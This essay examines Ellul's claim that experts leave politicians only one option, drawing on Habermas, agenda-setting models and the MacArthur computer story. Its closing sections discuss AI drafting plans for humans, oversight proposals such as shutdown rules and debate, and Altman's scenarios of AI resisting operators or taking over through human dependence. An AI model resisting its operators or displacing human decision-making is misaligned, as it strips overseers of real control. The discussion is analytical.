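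The defence community is a weak example for Meynaud, since Ellul credits Meynaud's own book with showing how the technicians eventually got their way. Church schools are a better one. In December 1959 Michel Debré, de Gaulle's prime minister, put through a law under which the state pays the teachers at private schools, mostly Catholic ones, that sign a contract and follow the national curriculum. France could instead have given these schools nothing, or absorbed them into the state system, and both ideas had many supporters. No expert could calculate which of these policies was right, though lawyers could have drafted the law for any of them.

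Ellul's final defence is that wholly independent political decisions are ephemeral, and that the public regards the matters politicians settle alone as secondary. Debré's law has lasted more than sixty-five years, and roughly one French pupil in six attends a school with such a contract. When a Socialist government tried to bring those schools into a unified public system in 1984, close to a million people marched in Paris and the government withdrew its bill. So politicians made a lasting choice on this subject, and the public plainly didn't think it secondary.

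Ellul is more convincing against his critics' remedies. Meynaud wanted to restore parliament's influence and modernise the political parties, but he was vague about how. The jurist André Hauriou proposed giving parliament technical competence of its own. Ellul objected that deputies who judge by mathematical results have no choices left to make. Hauriou answered that the choices come before the technical study. Ellul called this a defeat, because parliament would then not have declined, yet Hauriou himself said it had. Ellul's inference is a little hasty, since parliament could have lost those choices to the cabinet, as it certainly lost some of them after 1958.

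### The technical state

In 1961 the West German sociologist Helmut Schelsky gave much the same account as Ellul, but without the alarm. He described a "technical state" that has merged with modern technology and has to obey the constraints of its own instruments. He called these constraints *Sachgesetzlichkeiten*, roughly the laws inherent in the matter at hand. For example, a government that runs railways, an air force and a currency has to do whatever keeps them working, regardless of what it promised voters.

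In the central passage, which Greven (1987) quotes in *"Technischer Staat" als Ideologie und Utopie*, Schelsky says that technical laws take the place of political norms and statutes. Nobody can enact these laws by a political decision, and it makes no sense to hold them as convictions. They also replace the will of the people and leave little to vote on, so the idea of democracy loses its "classical substance". People produce these laws themselves, through science and work.

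Schelsky and Ellul agree almost completely about the loss of political choice. Both think technical analysis identifies one best course, and that elections and parliaments can survive after losing most of their purpose. Neither thinks the technicians have become the new rulers.

But Schelsky and Ellul disagree about what happens to power. Schelsky expects the old power of persons over persons to fade, because everyone, including the government, obeys the same impersonal laws. Ellul sees the state growing everywhere, and he considers its control over the individual much more serious than economic alienation. Marxists hoped that the state would wither away once it had only things to administer. Ellul replies that in the Soviet Union this change would make the state absolute. His view of power seems more accurate than Schelsky's, because a tax office that follows a formula may have no discretion,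 but it still takes people's money and they can't refuse.

Schelsky and Ellul differ even more in how they judge the technical state. Schelsky presents it as a condition to which modern people have to adjust, and Ellul despised that kind of advice. He complains that his contemporaries regard adapting to circumstances as the highest wisdom, and he finds the same attitude in Lenin's theory of law, Hitler's theory of treaties and de Gaulle's phrase "things being what they are". In Ellul's view, law and politics exist to build something stable that circumstances wouldn't have produced. He writes that people can recover a value in collective life only if they give up their myths about politics and see it as it is.

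Greven, a German political scientist, attacks the description that both men share. He denies that there is one best way even in engineering, since any fairly complex problem has several solutions. When social scientists think they see a technically best solution, he says, they are usually looking at the most profitable one under existing social and economic conditions. Engineers can at least compare designs by a common measure, such as the energy each one needs, but no common measure exists for competing values. Greven also objects that Schelsky assumed that technology develops autonomously when he should have tested this claim. As examples of what a test might examine, he lists disputes of his own day that he says no technical law decides, including abortion, NATO membership, the recognition of East Germany, and the nuclear plants at Kalkar and Wackersdorf.

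The fate of the two nuclear plants has since tested Ellul's claim that no government can change what has been started. When Greven spoke at a congress in Hamburg in 1986, builders had nearly finished the fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, at a cost of about seven billion marks. The state government of North Rhine-Westphalia would not license it to operate, and the federal government gave the project up in 1991. Wackersdorf, a plant for reprocessing spent fuel, fits his thesis better. Its owners abandoned it half-built in 1989, but largely because reprocessing in France was cheaper, the sort of reason Ellul would have predicted.

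Greven calls the whole idea of the technical state false. *Schelskys Theorie des technischen Staates* (1987), a paper from the same congress, is less critical. It finds that Schelsky does not directly indicate what new forms of social control his technical state would need, but it presents the theory as a useful guide to topics worth studying. One such topic is people's fascination with technology, which makes technical measures easier to push through and justify. This fascination would help to explain why ministers defer to a technical proposal even when they have a good alternative.

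### Habermas's three models

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) criticised Schelsky, among others. In 1963 he distinguished three ways politicians and experts can work together. In *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*, Sager (2007) summarises them by which side dominates and uses them to compare alcohol prevention in the Swiss cantons.

In the decisionist model, which owes much to Max Weber, politicians with little scientific knowledge dominate a professional administration. People can use science to find the means to an end, but not to choose the end, so politicians ultimately choose ends by an act of will. Experts then find the means. Voters approve or reject the leaders but have no part in working out the ends.

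In the technocratic model, specialised and scientifically well-informed administrators dominate the politicians. Ends such as growth and security look settled, and experts work out how to reach them, so politicians have nothing left to choose and public debate can at best delay decisions. Schelsky's technical state and Ellul's ministers both fit this model.

In the pragmatist model, politicians and experts revise ends and means together, with neither side dominating, and Habermas wants them to do so in public discussion. The French debate of 1963 about a fourth week of paid holiday shows how this might work. People say they want the extra week, and planners reply that it would mean building a certain number fewer classrooms. On learning this, some people want the holiday less. Others ask whether the country could build classrooms more cheaply, so the planners study that question.

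Habermas shares Ellul's objection to the democratic Plan. Both hold that ends and means can't be separated, so politicians can't decide the ends and leave the means to planners. But they react differently when the facts change a citizen's wish. Ellul complains that the citizen may no longer recognise the wish once a planner has translated it into figures. Habermas would see nothing wrong with that if the citizen had taken part in the translation and could still object to the result.

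Habermas also draws a distinction that Ellul lacks, between technical and practical questions. He explains it in *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*, a lecture he gave in Yugoslavia in 1968. Technical questions are about how to choose and organise the means to a given goal, while practical questions are about which norms of common life people have good reasons to accept or reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas*, he was adapting Aristotle's contrast between *techne* and *praxis*, roughly making and acting. The two kinds of question call for different kinds of reasons, even though a government has to discuss them together. A planner who ranks dams above oil wells because they cost less over forty years has answered a technical question. Whether cost over forty years should decide the matter is a practical question,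 which the planner can't answer by comparing costs.

### Necessity as an ideology

If practical questions don't go away, Habermas has to explain why people stop asking them. His lecture starts from the growth of the interventionist state. Governments now have to keep the economy stable and growing, he argues, so politics becomes a matter of preventing breakdowns, "just to keep the system going". These tasks are technical, and solving them doesn't require public debate. Debate could even get in the way, because people might question the arrangements that made the tasks look technical, such as investment for private profit. The system therefore works better if most people stay out of politics.

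People still need a reason to accept this, and Habermas finds one in the philosopher Herbert Marcuse's argument that science and technology had themselves become an ideology. Economic growth depends on scientific and technical progress, which seems to follow laws of its own, and policy then seems to follow from that progress. Elections become only a choice between rival teams of administrators. Habermas calls this view a false consciousness, because "social interests still determine, as always," the direction and pace of technical progress.

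Habermas thinks technocratic ideology works differently from older ideologies, which promised a just society and could be criticized for failing to deliver it. Technocratic ideology offers money and free time instead, and hides the fact that there is anything to decide. Ellul had noticed the same exchange when he wrote that "liberty" had come to mean a rising standard of living and holidays.

The charge of ideology needs more support than Habermas gives it. A claim that only one option exists can suit somebody's interests and still be true. To show that it hides an interest, a critic has to find a workable alternative that the claim obscured, and then show who gained. Habermas doesn't do this for any particular decision in the lecture. He also admits that the interests involved no longer belong clearly to one class, because they have merged with a general interest in keeping the system going.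 That makes it difficult to say whom the ideology serves.

Greven thinks that anyone who asks who benefits from modern weapons, or from a transport system built around the private car, will find particular interests and political decisions behind them. In his view, the people who make such decisions present them as the only objective course to protect them from criticism, but they argue and bargain among themselves and know that things could have turned out otherwise, so only outsiders believe the decisions were necessary. Ellul thinks nearly the opposite, that the politicians are the ones who fail to notice what is driving them. A historian with access to cabinet papers could settle this for a given decision by checking whether the ministers discussed other options before they announced that there were none.

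Politicians later turned the claim of necessity into a slogan. In the early 1980s Margaret Thatcher defended her economic policy in Britain by saying that there was no alternative. In March 1981, 364 economists wrote to *The Times* that there were alternative policies and that the government should adopt them. Economists still argue about who was right, but Thatcher was claiming necessity against many technicians, whereas in Ellul's account the technicians tell the politician that she has no choice. Thatcher had chosen both her policy and the advisers who supported it, and the slogan made that choice look like a necessity.

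Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, used the word *alternativlos*, "without alternative", for the emergency loans to Greece in 2010. A jury of German linguists named it the worst word of that year because it wrongly suggests there is nothing to discuss. One alternative was to make Greece's private creditors, including German and French banks, take losses at once. European governments imposed such losses in 2012, when the creditors gave up more than half the face value of their bonds. By then many of the banks had reduced their holdings, and public lenders carried much more of the risk. The case supports Habermas's argument, because the talk of necessity drew attention away from the question of who should pay. Merkel's defenders can answer that in May 2010, less than two years after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, an immediate default might have brought down banks across Europe. They may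 be right, but a parliament can weigh that argument about risk against other arguments.

Ellul had already raised a difficulty for anyone who blames capitalism for technocratic politics. He pointed out that the move to socialism had changed none of the political tendencies he described, and that the American state of 1960 resembled the Soviet state more than it resembled the American state of 1910. If politicians present their choices as necessities to protect private profit, Soviet politicians had no reason to do so. Habermas could reply that Soviet officials had their own interests to protect. That seems right, and Ellul himself took the idea of a bureaucratic class seriously, but it means that private capital is only one of the interests a claim of necessity can hide.

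Greven also turns the charge against Habermas. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas divides society into a "system", chiefly the economy and the administration, and a "lifeworld", where people reach agreement by talking. Greven objects that this division puts the system's efficiency beyond question, much as Schelsky had done. If Greven is right, Habermas had by then conceded much of what he once denied. Ellul had meanwhile hardened his own view. In *The Technological System* (1980, first published in French in 1977), he held that technology was the main determining factor in society and had also become a system.

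In the 1960s, at least, Habermas denied that the constraint was inescapable. He thought people had let certain interests set the terms of technical progress and had stopped discussing them, but could start again. He also thought the arrangement was fragile, because a state that offers its citizens income and leisure instead of a say can offer little justification if they ask for a say as well. But his remedy requires a public willing to examine the details, and Ellul's small inquiry about the fourth week of holiday suggests that few people do.

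## The view that power lies with whoever writes the list of options

Habermas blamed an ideology for stopping people from asking practical questions. Several American political scientists had a simpler explanation for routine approval. A minister may understand a plan, know what she wants, and believe there is more than one answer, yet still approve nearly everything that reaches her desk because other people decide what reaches it. On this view, power belongs to whoever controls the option set, the list of alternatives before the person who decides.

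Ellul came close to this position when he objected that planners who cut dozens of possible plans down to five have made the choice that matters. This objection is hard to reconcile with his denial that technicians hold power, and he didn't develop it.

### Which quarrels become politics

In *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of *The Semisovereign People*, Schattschneider (1960) wrote that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He had used almost the same words in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), his presidential address to the American Political Science Association. He meant the questions over which a whole country takes sides, not just the options in a civil servant's memo.

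Schattschneider argues that any modern society has billions of possible conflicts and can pursue very few of them. People who want to win one fight need allies they disagree with about something else, so they have to drop that other quarrel. The same voters therefore form different majorities on different questions. In the 1890s, poor farmers in the American South and West were uniting in the Populist movement. A revival of the old hostility between North and South split them and, in his account, left conservatives in charge of both regions. The farmers could lose without changing their minds about any of their goals.

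Institutions do much to determine which conflicts reach a political decision. Schattschneider writes that one of the surest ways to stop a conflict is to provide no arena for it, or no public agency with the power to act. People across a large metropolitan area may share a grievance, but if no government covers the whole area, nobody can put a remedy to the vote. He calls organisation "the mobilization of bias" because every set of procedures makes some quarrels easier to pursue than others, much as the rules of football permit some kinds of violence and forbid others.

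Ellul also thought that organisations narrow choice, and that whenever an organisation grows larger and more complex, necessity constrains it more. His example was the World Council of Churches, which he thought had become rigid as more churches joined. But he treats the narrowing as an unintended effect of size. Schattschneider's account gives a reason to ask who benefits, since a procedure that keeps a question out of politics helps people who like things as they are.

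In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used this idea to criticize how other political scientists studied power. Researchers such as Robert Dahl, who had studied New Haven, picked out important decisions and recorded who got their way. Bachrach and Baratz thought this method captured only one of power's two "faces". People also exercise power when they confine public debate to questions that are safe for them, and then there is no decision to record. They describe a professor who resolves to attack his college's policies at the next faculty meeting but then stays silent there. He may fear that his colleagues will think him disloyal, or expect no one to agree with him.

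The example also shows what is wrong with the idea. If the head of the college has threatened the professor, somebody has kept the question off the agenda, but if the professor has merely guessed that he would find no support, it is much less clear that anyone has exercised power over him. Debnam made a similar objection in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975). He argues that Bachrach and Baratz's term "nondecision" covers both covert control and the general bias of a system, and that their approach does not help anyone investigate a real case. This is a serious problem for a rival to Ellul's theory, because a bias that nobody controls looks very much like the necessity Ellul describes.

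The political scientist Matthew Crenson studied two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with filthy air. East Chicago passed a law against the smoke in 1949, while Gary, where a single company, U.S. Steel, was far more dominant, waited until 1962. Crenson thought the company's reputation for power had kept the question off Gary's agenda with little open lobbying. Technical necessity can't explain the delay, since the town next door had already passed such a law, but it remains uncertain how much of the delay the company caused on purpose.

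### A yes-or-no vote

The list of options can be a single proposal that people can only accept or refuse. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) works out how much the person who writes the proposal can get.

Romer and Rosenthal had American school budgets in mind. By a count they cite, twenty-two states then required referendums on local school taxes and budgets. A school board or superintendent draws up the budget, and the voters say yes or no. If they say no, the schools get a fallback amount determined by law, which might be last year's amount or nothing, and the proposer can't change it. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer wants as much money as possible, but they allow that a superintendent may sincerely believe the town needs better schools.

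In an invented example, a single decider wants to spend 50, and her loss is the distance between 50 and the amount spent. If she refuses the proposal, spending will be 20, which is a loss of 30. Any proposal from 20 to 80 is at least as good for her as refusing, so she approves it (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes). The proposer wants 90 and knows her preferences, so he offers 80, and she accepts. Her loss is 30, the same as if she had refused.

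In general, if she wants *m* and the fallback *q* is lower, the highest proposal that passes is *m* + (*m* − *q*), or 2*m* − *q*. In the table, she still wants 50 and the proposer still wants 90.

| Fallback | Highest proposal that passes | What the proposer offers | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

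She approves the proposal in every row, so her acceptance rate is 100 per cent, yet spending ranges from 50 to 90. With a fallback of 60, she would refuse anything higher, so the proposer would propose nothing. She would be left with 60 because she can't make a proposal of her own.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the effect of the fallback with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the state of the old one, provided the new one was worth building. In their example with three voters, if the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a new one so expensive that all three would have preferred to spend less. So a plan that everyone can see is better than nothing may still be far from the best one available.

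Romer and Rosenthal later tested the model on school districts in Oregon, and the results supported it. A district there could levy a certain amount without asking the voters, and that amount grew by 6 per cent a year from a base that depended on the district's spending in 1916. Districts with a low base had to go to the voters every year, and in many of them the fallback was zero. The model predicts that, other things being equal, these districts will spend more than districts with a high base. If competition gave voters the budget they wanted, the 1916 figure should make no difference. Technical necessity would not explain a difference either, since a school's needs in the 1970s hardly depend on what its district spent in 1916.

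The model also makes some popular reforms look unwise. In 1976 the US Congress was considering a bill to weed out outdated federal programmes by making most programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that the change could help agencies whose programmes most people want to keep, because a committee will approve a generous budget for a service it can't let disappear. By the same reasoning, voters can be better off if a school board may levy some tax without their consent, because the board can then no longer threaten them with closed schools.

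The basic model has a single vote and a proposer who knows exactly what every voter will accept. A proposer who knows less might ask for too much and lose, and voters do sometimes reject school budgets. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) extended the analysis to uncertain turnout and a series of elections.

Even in the basic model, the decider has some power. With a fallback of 20, if she comes to want 40 instead of 50, the highest proposal that passes drops from 80 to 60. This isn't ratification in the strict sense, because her wishes cut spending by 20 even though she drafted and refused nothing. A fallback of zero brings her much closer to ratification. Anyone who wants to spend 45 or more will then accept 90, so a decider who wants 45 gets the same plan as one who wants 85. Both are in the position of Ellul's minister, although no calculation has shown that 90 is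 the only feasible amount.

### A second proposal

Suppose the treasury, which wants spending of 10, can also propose a plan to the decider. The road department wants 90 and offers 80. The treasury can beat that with 25, because 25 is closer to 50 than 80 is. The department answers with 70, the treasury with 35, and so on until both offer about 50. This is the standard result for two candidates competing for votes, who both do best by promising what the median voter wants.

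Romer and Rosenthal leave open whether competition among agenda setters would go that far. People who want low spending have a good reason to organise, but organising is expensive, especially where the rules make it hard to put forward an alternative. Open competition may also fail to produce a decision, whereas a single proposer always produces one. In their bridge example, once the old bridge is moderately good, majorities can go round in a circle, with every option losing to another.

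Whether the rivals converge on 50 also depends on what they want. If both want 90 and care only about the amount spent, neither gains by proposing less than the other, and both can propose 80. If one wants 90 and the other 70, the decider gets 70. Two proposers who want the same amount can still end up at 50 if each also gains from having his own plan chosen, as a building firm does when it bids for a contract. A minister who asks for a second plan therefore needs to know what its proposers want and what they gain if she picks it.

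### Why approve a plan unread?

Unlike Romer and Rosenthal's voters, a minister often doesn't know what she is approving. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why she may still reasonably approve it. Formal authority, the right to decide, often comes without real authority, or effective control. They observe, for example, that a country's president controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

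Their model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, who looks for projects on her behalf. They face at least three projects, which at first look alike to both. For each of them, at least one project is bad enough to rule out choosing blindly. Both then try to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. If she succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent succeeds, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it. If neither succeeds, they do nothing.

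Another number, *a*, measures how closely their interests align. It is the share of her best possible payoff that she can expect from the agent's favourite project. In the simplest case, only two projects are worth considering. One would give her the full payoff and the other nothing, so *a* is the probability that she and the agent prefer the same one.

Take a busy minister with *E* = 0.1 and a diligent department with *e* = 0.9. She is informed, and decides for herself, 10 per cent of the time. The department is informed and she isn't in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of cases, and there the department has real authority. In the remaining 9 per cent nobody knows enough to recommend anything. Before subtracting the effort of getting informed, her expected share of the best payoff is

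*E* + (1 − *E*)*ea* = 0.1 + 0.81*a*.

She gets 0.829 of the best payoff if *a* is 0.9 and 0.505 if *a* is 0.5. She approves the same share of plans unread in both cases, so you can't tell from that share how well the department serves her.

If she refused everything she hadn't checked, she would get only 0.1. Even a department that shares her preferences half the time makes her about five times better off. Checking more would help, but perhaps not much. Doubling *E* to 0.2 would gain her 0.019 with the congruent department and 0.055 with the other, so it makes sense to read less from people whose aims she shares.

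Reading more can even make the minister worse off, because an agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects. Suppose that when she doubles her reading, the congruent department's staff become discouraged and *e* falls to 0.8. Her expected share then drops from 0.829 to 0.776. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should always give its managers somewhat more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise. A manager's lack of time might convince subordinates that she won't interfere, which a promise alone would not do.

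Ellul doesn't consider that a minister might have chosen this kind of ignorance. She may also let her officials decide small matters, even when she knows of a better option, and intervene only on what she cares about. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this deference from rubber-stamping. A superior who deals with many subordinates over a long time can build a reputation for deferring on small matters, which encourages them to keep bringing her ideas.

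The defence of unread approval assumes that the worst plan the agent would recommend is no worse for the principal than doing nothing. Suppose that a plan she would have liked is worth 1 to her and any other plan leaves her *L* worse off. She then gains on average from approving unread only if *a* is greater than (1 − *a*)*L*. When *a* is 0.9, *L* has to be below 9, and when *a* is 0.5, below 1. Unread approval may be good enough for office furniture, but it's a poor basis for approving a uranium plant. Aghion and Tirole point out that even an uninformed principal can use her authority in such a case if the agent has evidence she can verify, by refusing to sign until he shows her that the plan isn't harmful.

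The department can also help keep her ignorant. An agent whose aims differ greatly from the principal's has a reason to withhold background information that would help her investigate, since she may overrule him once she is informed. In the model, he gains from sharing it only if he can expect her favourite project to give him more than a fraction *e* of his own best payoff. With *e* at 0.9, their interests would have to be very close. The maintenance workers in Crozier's tobacco factories behaved in much this way when they kept the repair instructions to themselves.

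Urgency has a similar effect. The sooner a project will lose its value, the less time the principal should spend investigating before she approves it. Ellul complained that the public won't give a politician three months to think, and in this model a hurried minister would approve more plans without reading them. But unlike technical necessity, delay is something a parliament can allow for.

Aghion and Tirole warn that measuring a superior's real authority by how often she overrules her staff misses self-censorship. If officials know that a minister detests nuclear power, they won't send her plans for a reactor. She may then approve everything they do send and still be firmly in charge.

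### A bad result or a lost choice?

In both models, routine approval does harm by producing a worse result for the person who approves. In one, the decider wanted 50 and got 80, and in the other, the minister got half of the best payoff. If the proposer had also wanted 50, the decider would have got what she wanted and, under Romer and Rosenthal's analysis, would have had no complaint. Ellul would still object that a minister who signs the only plan in front of her has settled neither ends nor means, even if the plan suits her.

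A better fallback gives the decider a better result without adding any options. If the fallback rises from 20 to 45, the proposer has to lower the proposal from 80 to 55, but the decider still sees only one plan and still approves it.

If rival proposers compete until both offer the 50 she wants, she has two identical plans and nothing to choose between, so by Ellul's definition politics has disappeared. Yet the outcome depends entirely on her goals, since both would have offered 40 if she had wanted 40. Ellul's definition seems too strict here, because it would count her as having decided nothing when everyone is competing to please her.

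His concern about ends and means is harder to dismiss. Both models assume that the decider knows she wants 50 before she sees any plans. But people often find out what they want by comparing what they would have to give up under different plans, as the French might have done with the fourth week of holiday. A minister who has only ever seen one plan for electricity may have no settled view of how much a flooded valley matters to her. Whoever writes the list can then influence the 50 as well as the 80. In that case, the distance from 50 doesn't measure all the harm of losing the choice, because the list-writer has helped shape the 50.

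We can only infer how Ellul would have answered Romer and Rosenthal. He would probably treat rival proposers as he treated disagreeing experts. They share the same criteria, so a second team only repeats the first team's calculation. In the example, both teams want 90 and both offer 80. He could add that refusing is hardly an option, since he wrote that the penalty for an inefficient course is now "elimination pure and simple", which amounts to a fallback near zero.

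This is a better argument for technical necessity than the one he gave, but it depends on both claims. A terrible fallback alone gives power to whoever makes the proposal, and people with different aims would use that power differently. The fallback may also result from somebody's decision. Ellul recalls predicting, three months after Fidel Castro took power in Cuba, that Castro would have to join the Soviet bloc, and he was right. But in July 1960 the United States slashed its purchases of Cuban sugar, and in October it banned most exports to the island, while the Soviet Union offered to buy sugar and supply oil. Castro might have chosen the Soviet side anyway, but President Eisenhower had made the alternative much worse, and no technical necessity forced him to.

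The claim about shared criteria must be true in some places. Many of France's senior state engineers went to the same school, the École polytechnique, and two of them working in the same ministry might well have produced the same plan. A treasury and a health department would be much less likely to do so. Competing AI models may also have more in common than competing ministries do, and if so, a second model would add little. M. Halff's proposal that parliament choose among five or six outline plans looks better if rival teams with different aims write them, because no single office then narrows the list. Somebody still has to choose the teams, however.

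## Humans set goals and AI drafts plans: the case for control and the case for ratification

Ellul had already considered what would happen if a computer replaced the experts who prepare a minister's options. In *The Technological Society*, he argues that experts usually leave only one reasonable solution, then repeats a story from the journalist Robert Jungk. Jungk claimed that "electronic brains" at the US National Bureau of Standards were already making decisions nobody could challenge. One of them, the "EAC" or "Washington Oracle", had supposedly decided that President Harry Truman should recall General Douglas MacArthur from the Korean War. It had reportedly first solved equations containing every strategic and economic variable in the general's plan.

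Ellul tells the story "with all possible reservations", but he adds that it is confirmed by the many economic problems, some bordering on politics, that the American government had given to computers. These examples show only that officials used computers.

### Did a computer recall MacArthur?

The computer in Ellul's story almost certainly did not model a war with China. Ellul probably found the story in Robert Jungk's first book, published in 1952, which collected his reports from early-1950s America, according to *Robert Jungk. Der Wissensvermittler* (2012). The "EAC" must be SEAC, a computer that began useful work at the National Bureau of Standards in May 1950. *Computer Development at the National Bureau of Standards*, a history by the bureau's successor, NIST, says that the Air Force was urged to commission it by George Dantzig, who was applying linear programming, a method for finding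 the best use of limited resources, to economic problems. The machine therefore had some connection to military planning. But its memory at first held 3,072 bytes, enough for about 500 words of English, so it could hardly have represented such a war.

Newspapers encouraged people to think of such machines as rulers. In a June 1950 report, the New York Times introduced the computer as the "master" of the astronomical figures in military budgets (quoted in Ghosts of DC, 2026).

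Truman's diary for April 1951 (Truman Library, 1951) gives a different account of the decision. Truman writes that he had concluded that "our Big General in the Far East must be recalled", but he kept this from his advisers George Marshall, Dean Acheson, Averell Harriman and Omar Bradley. He told them to go over the matter again, and they unanimously recommended dismissal. Anyone counting acceptances would record that Truman approved his advisers' recommendation, though by his own account he had already decided.

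The case also involved more than the merits of a war plan. According to the Miller Center's *Truman relieves MacArthur of command*, MacArthur made his own offer to meet the Chinese when he learned that Truman wanted a negotiated settlement. He then wrote to a Republican congressman criticising the president's policy. Truman had to decide whether a general could do that, and linear programming has no method for answering that question.

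In 1956 the Austrian philosopher Günther Anders told a different version of the story, which Fuchs summarises in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*. In this version, MacArthur himself feeds data into a computer to find out whether the United States should intervene in Korea. This is no more credible than Ellul's version, since Truman sent troops within days of the North Korean invasion. But Anders draws a more useful lesson from it than Ellul does. The machine could process only quantitative data, so people had to enter deaths and ruined countries as profits or losses. If so, this conversion changes the goal before anyone sees a recommendation.

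In *The Technological System* (1977), Ellul gives computers a much larger place in his theory than he had before. He writes of the "inevitable presence of the computer" in processes that need information at every stage, and says that the circuits often end in a single control room. He compares this to a brain, but warns that this is only a simile and that the structure is not alive. It still needs a human who is well trained, attentive, aware of his responsibility and unlikely to go on strike. These qualities make a reliable operator, but none of them involves deciding what the process is for.

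In the early 1980s Ellul briefly hoped that small computers might help people build a less centralised society. By the time of *The Technological Bluff* (1988), he thought the chance had passed.

### The case for control

Ellul describes American reformers of the 1950s who wanted to separate the body that prepares decisions from the body that makes them. The expert would inform the politician, point out the possible solutions and their probable consequences, and then withdraw. Many people now propose a similar scheme in which an AI system takes the expert's place. People set the goals, the system works out the means, and people then approve the plan, reject it or switch the system off.

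AI systems also accept instructions in ordinary language, which SEAC could not. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience of bankers in July 2025 that models understand natural language and will generally obey if told to leave a factor out of a decision, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). This answers part of Anders's objection, because a minister can tell a model that she cares about the people in a valley without first putting a price on them. But the model still has to trade them off against the cost of electricity, and she may not notice how it did so.

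The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a precise way to separate ends from means. His slogan, "vote on values, but bet on beliefs", comes from the title of a 2013 paper. Voters would elect representatives to define and measure national welfare. Speculators would then bet on which policies would raise it, and a policy would become law when market prices clearly indicated that it would raise welfare.

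Suppose the representatives score national welfare from 0 to 100. In one market, people trade a share that pays out according to the future score if the country builds a dam. In a second market, they trade a share that pays out the same way if the country doesn't build it. Each market cancels its trades if its condition isn't met. If the first price is 62 and the second is 58, traders expect the dam to add four points, and the country builds it. AI systems could write the proposals and place the bets under the same rule. Anyone could add a proposal, so no official would control the list of options. If voters adopted a different measure of welfare, the prices would change and different projects would pass.

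Nobody approves the dam in Hanson's system, so no minister can be said to ratify it. Yet the goals determine the result, which is more than Ellul thought possible. The measure of those goals is hard to write. If it counts income and life expectancy but not the village that the dam will flood, the dam passes whenever it adds a little income. Representatives could add villages to the measure, but they may not think of it until they see the plan, the same difficulty Ellul found with the fourth week of holiday. Hanson's system works best for groups that already agree on one measurable end. MetaDAO, for example, a cryptocurrency organisation that has used markets of this kind since 2023, judges proposals by their effect on the price of its token.

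Other supporters of control emphasize the power to stop AI systems. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

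A rule like this would have mattered at Pierrelatte, because a planner that can't start without permission can't secretly commit a government to a project. But Ellul's ministers already had the right to cancel projects and dismiss engineers. They seldom used it because they saw no reasonable alternative, and requiring the planner to get permission doesn't create one. A minister will still approve the plan if the consequences of refusing are bad enough.

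Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Such limits might keep plans simple enough for people to follow. But they would not be enough to refute Ellul, because the ministers he described deferred to ordinary engineers and economists.

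A better argument is that checking a plan can be much easier than making one. A government with twenty projects can carry them out in more than two billion billion different orders. If there are forty cases where one project needs the output of another, finding an order that works may take skill, but a clerk can check any proposed order by looking at each case in turn. Similarly, a computer program can verify a formal mathematical proof step by step, even if none of the people using it could have found the proof.

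This works only for requirements that somebody has written down. The clerk can confirm that the schedule is possible, but not that it is the cheapest one or that the projects were worth doing. Checking that it is the cheapest may be as hard as drawing it up. Where a plan depends on a forecast, such as what a tax cut will do to employment, checking it takes roughly the same knowledge as writing it. So the argument is strong for timetables and bridges, but much weaker for most of a finance ministry's work.

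An official can also ask an AI for more than one plan. A model could draft all thirty-two outlines from Ellul's example of the French Plan in an afternoon, but Parliament would still have to read them. If it asked the model to pick the best five, Ellul's objection to shortlists would apply again. The model could instead group the plans by the sacrifices they require, such as closing hospitals or raising taxes. This would help deputies compare the plans, provided someone checked the grouping.

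The official can also ask for the case against the plan. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a formal version of this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge could settle questions he couldn't have answered alone. Ellul's ministers had nobody to make the case against Pierrelatte for them. If a minister today wanted to hear the case against a plan, he could ask an AI and would probably get a good answer.

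### The case for ratification

At the same conference in 2025, Altman described three ways AI might go badly wrong. Someone might use it as a weapon, or it might resist its operators. In the third scenario, models "kind of accidentally take over the world" because people come to rely on systems they can't understand. Altman imagined a US president who "cannot do better than following ChatGPT-7's recommendation but can't really understand it either". He imagined handing OpenAI over to the model for the same reason. Each decision to follow the advice might be right, he said, but society would have handed much of its decision-making to the system.

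This scenario fits Ellul's thesis. Nobody is plotting anything and the president keeps every legal power, but if she refuses, it will probably turn out badly for her.

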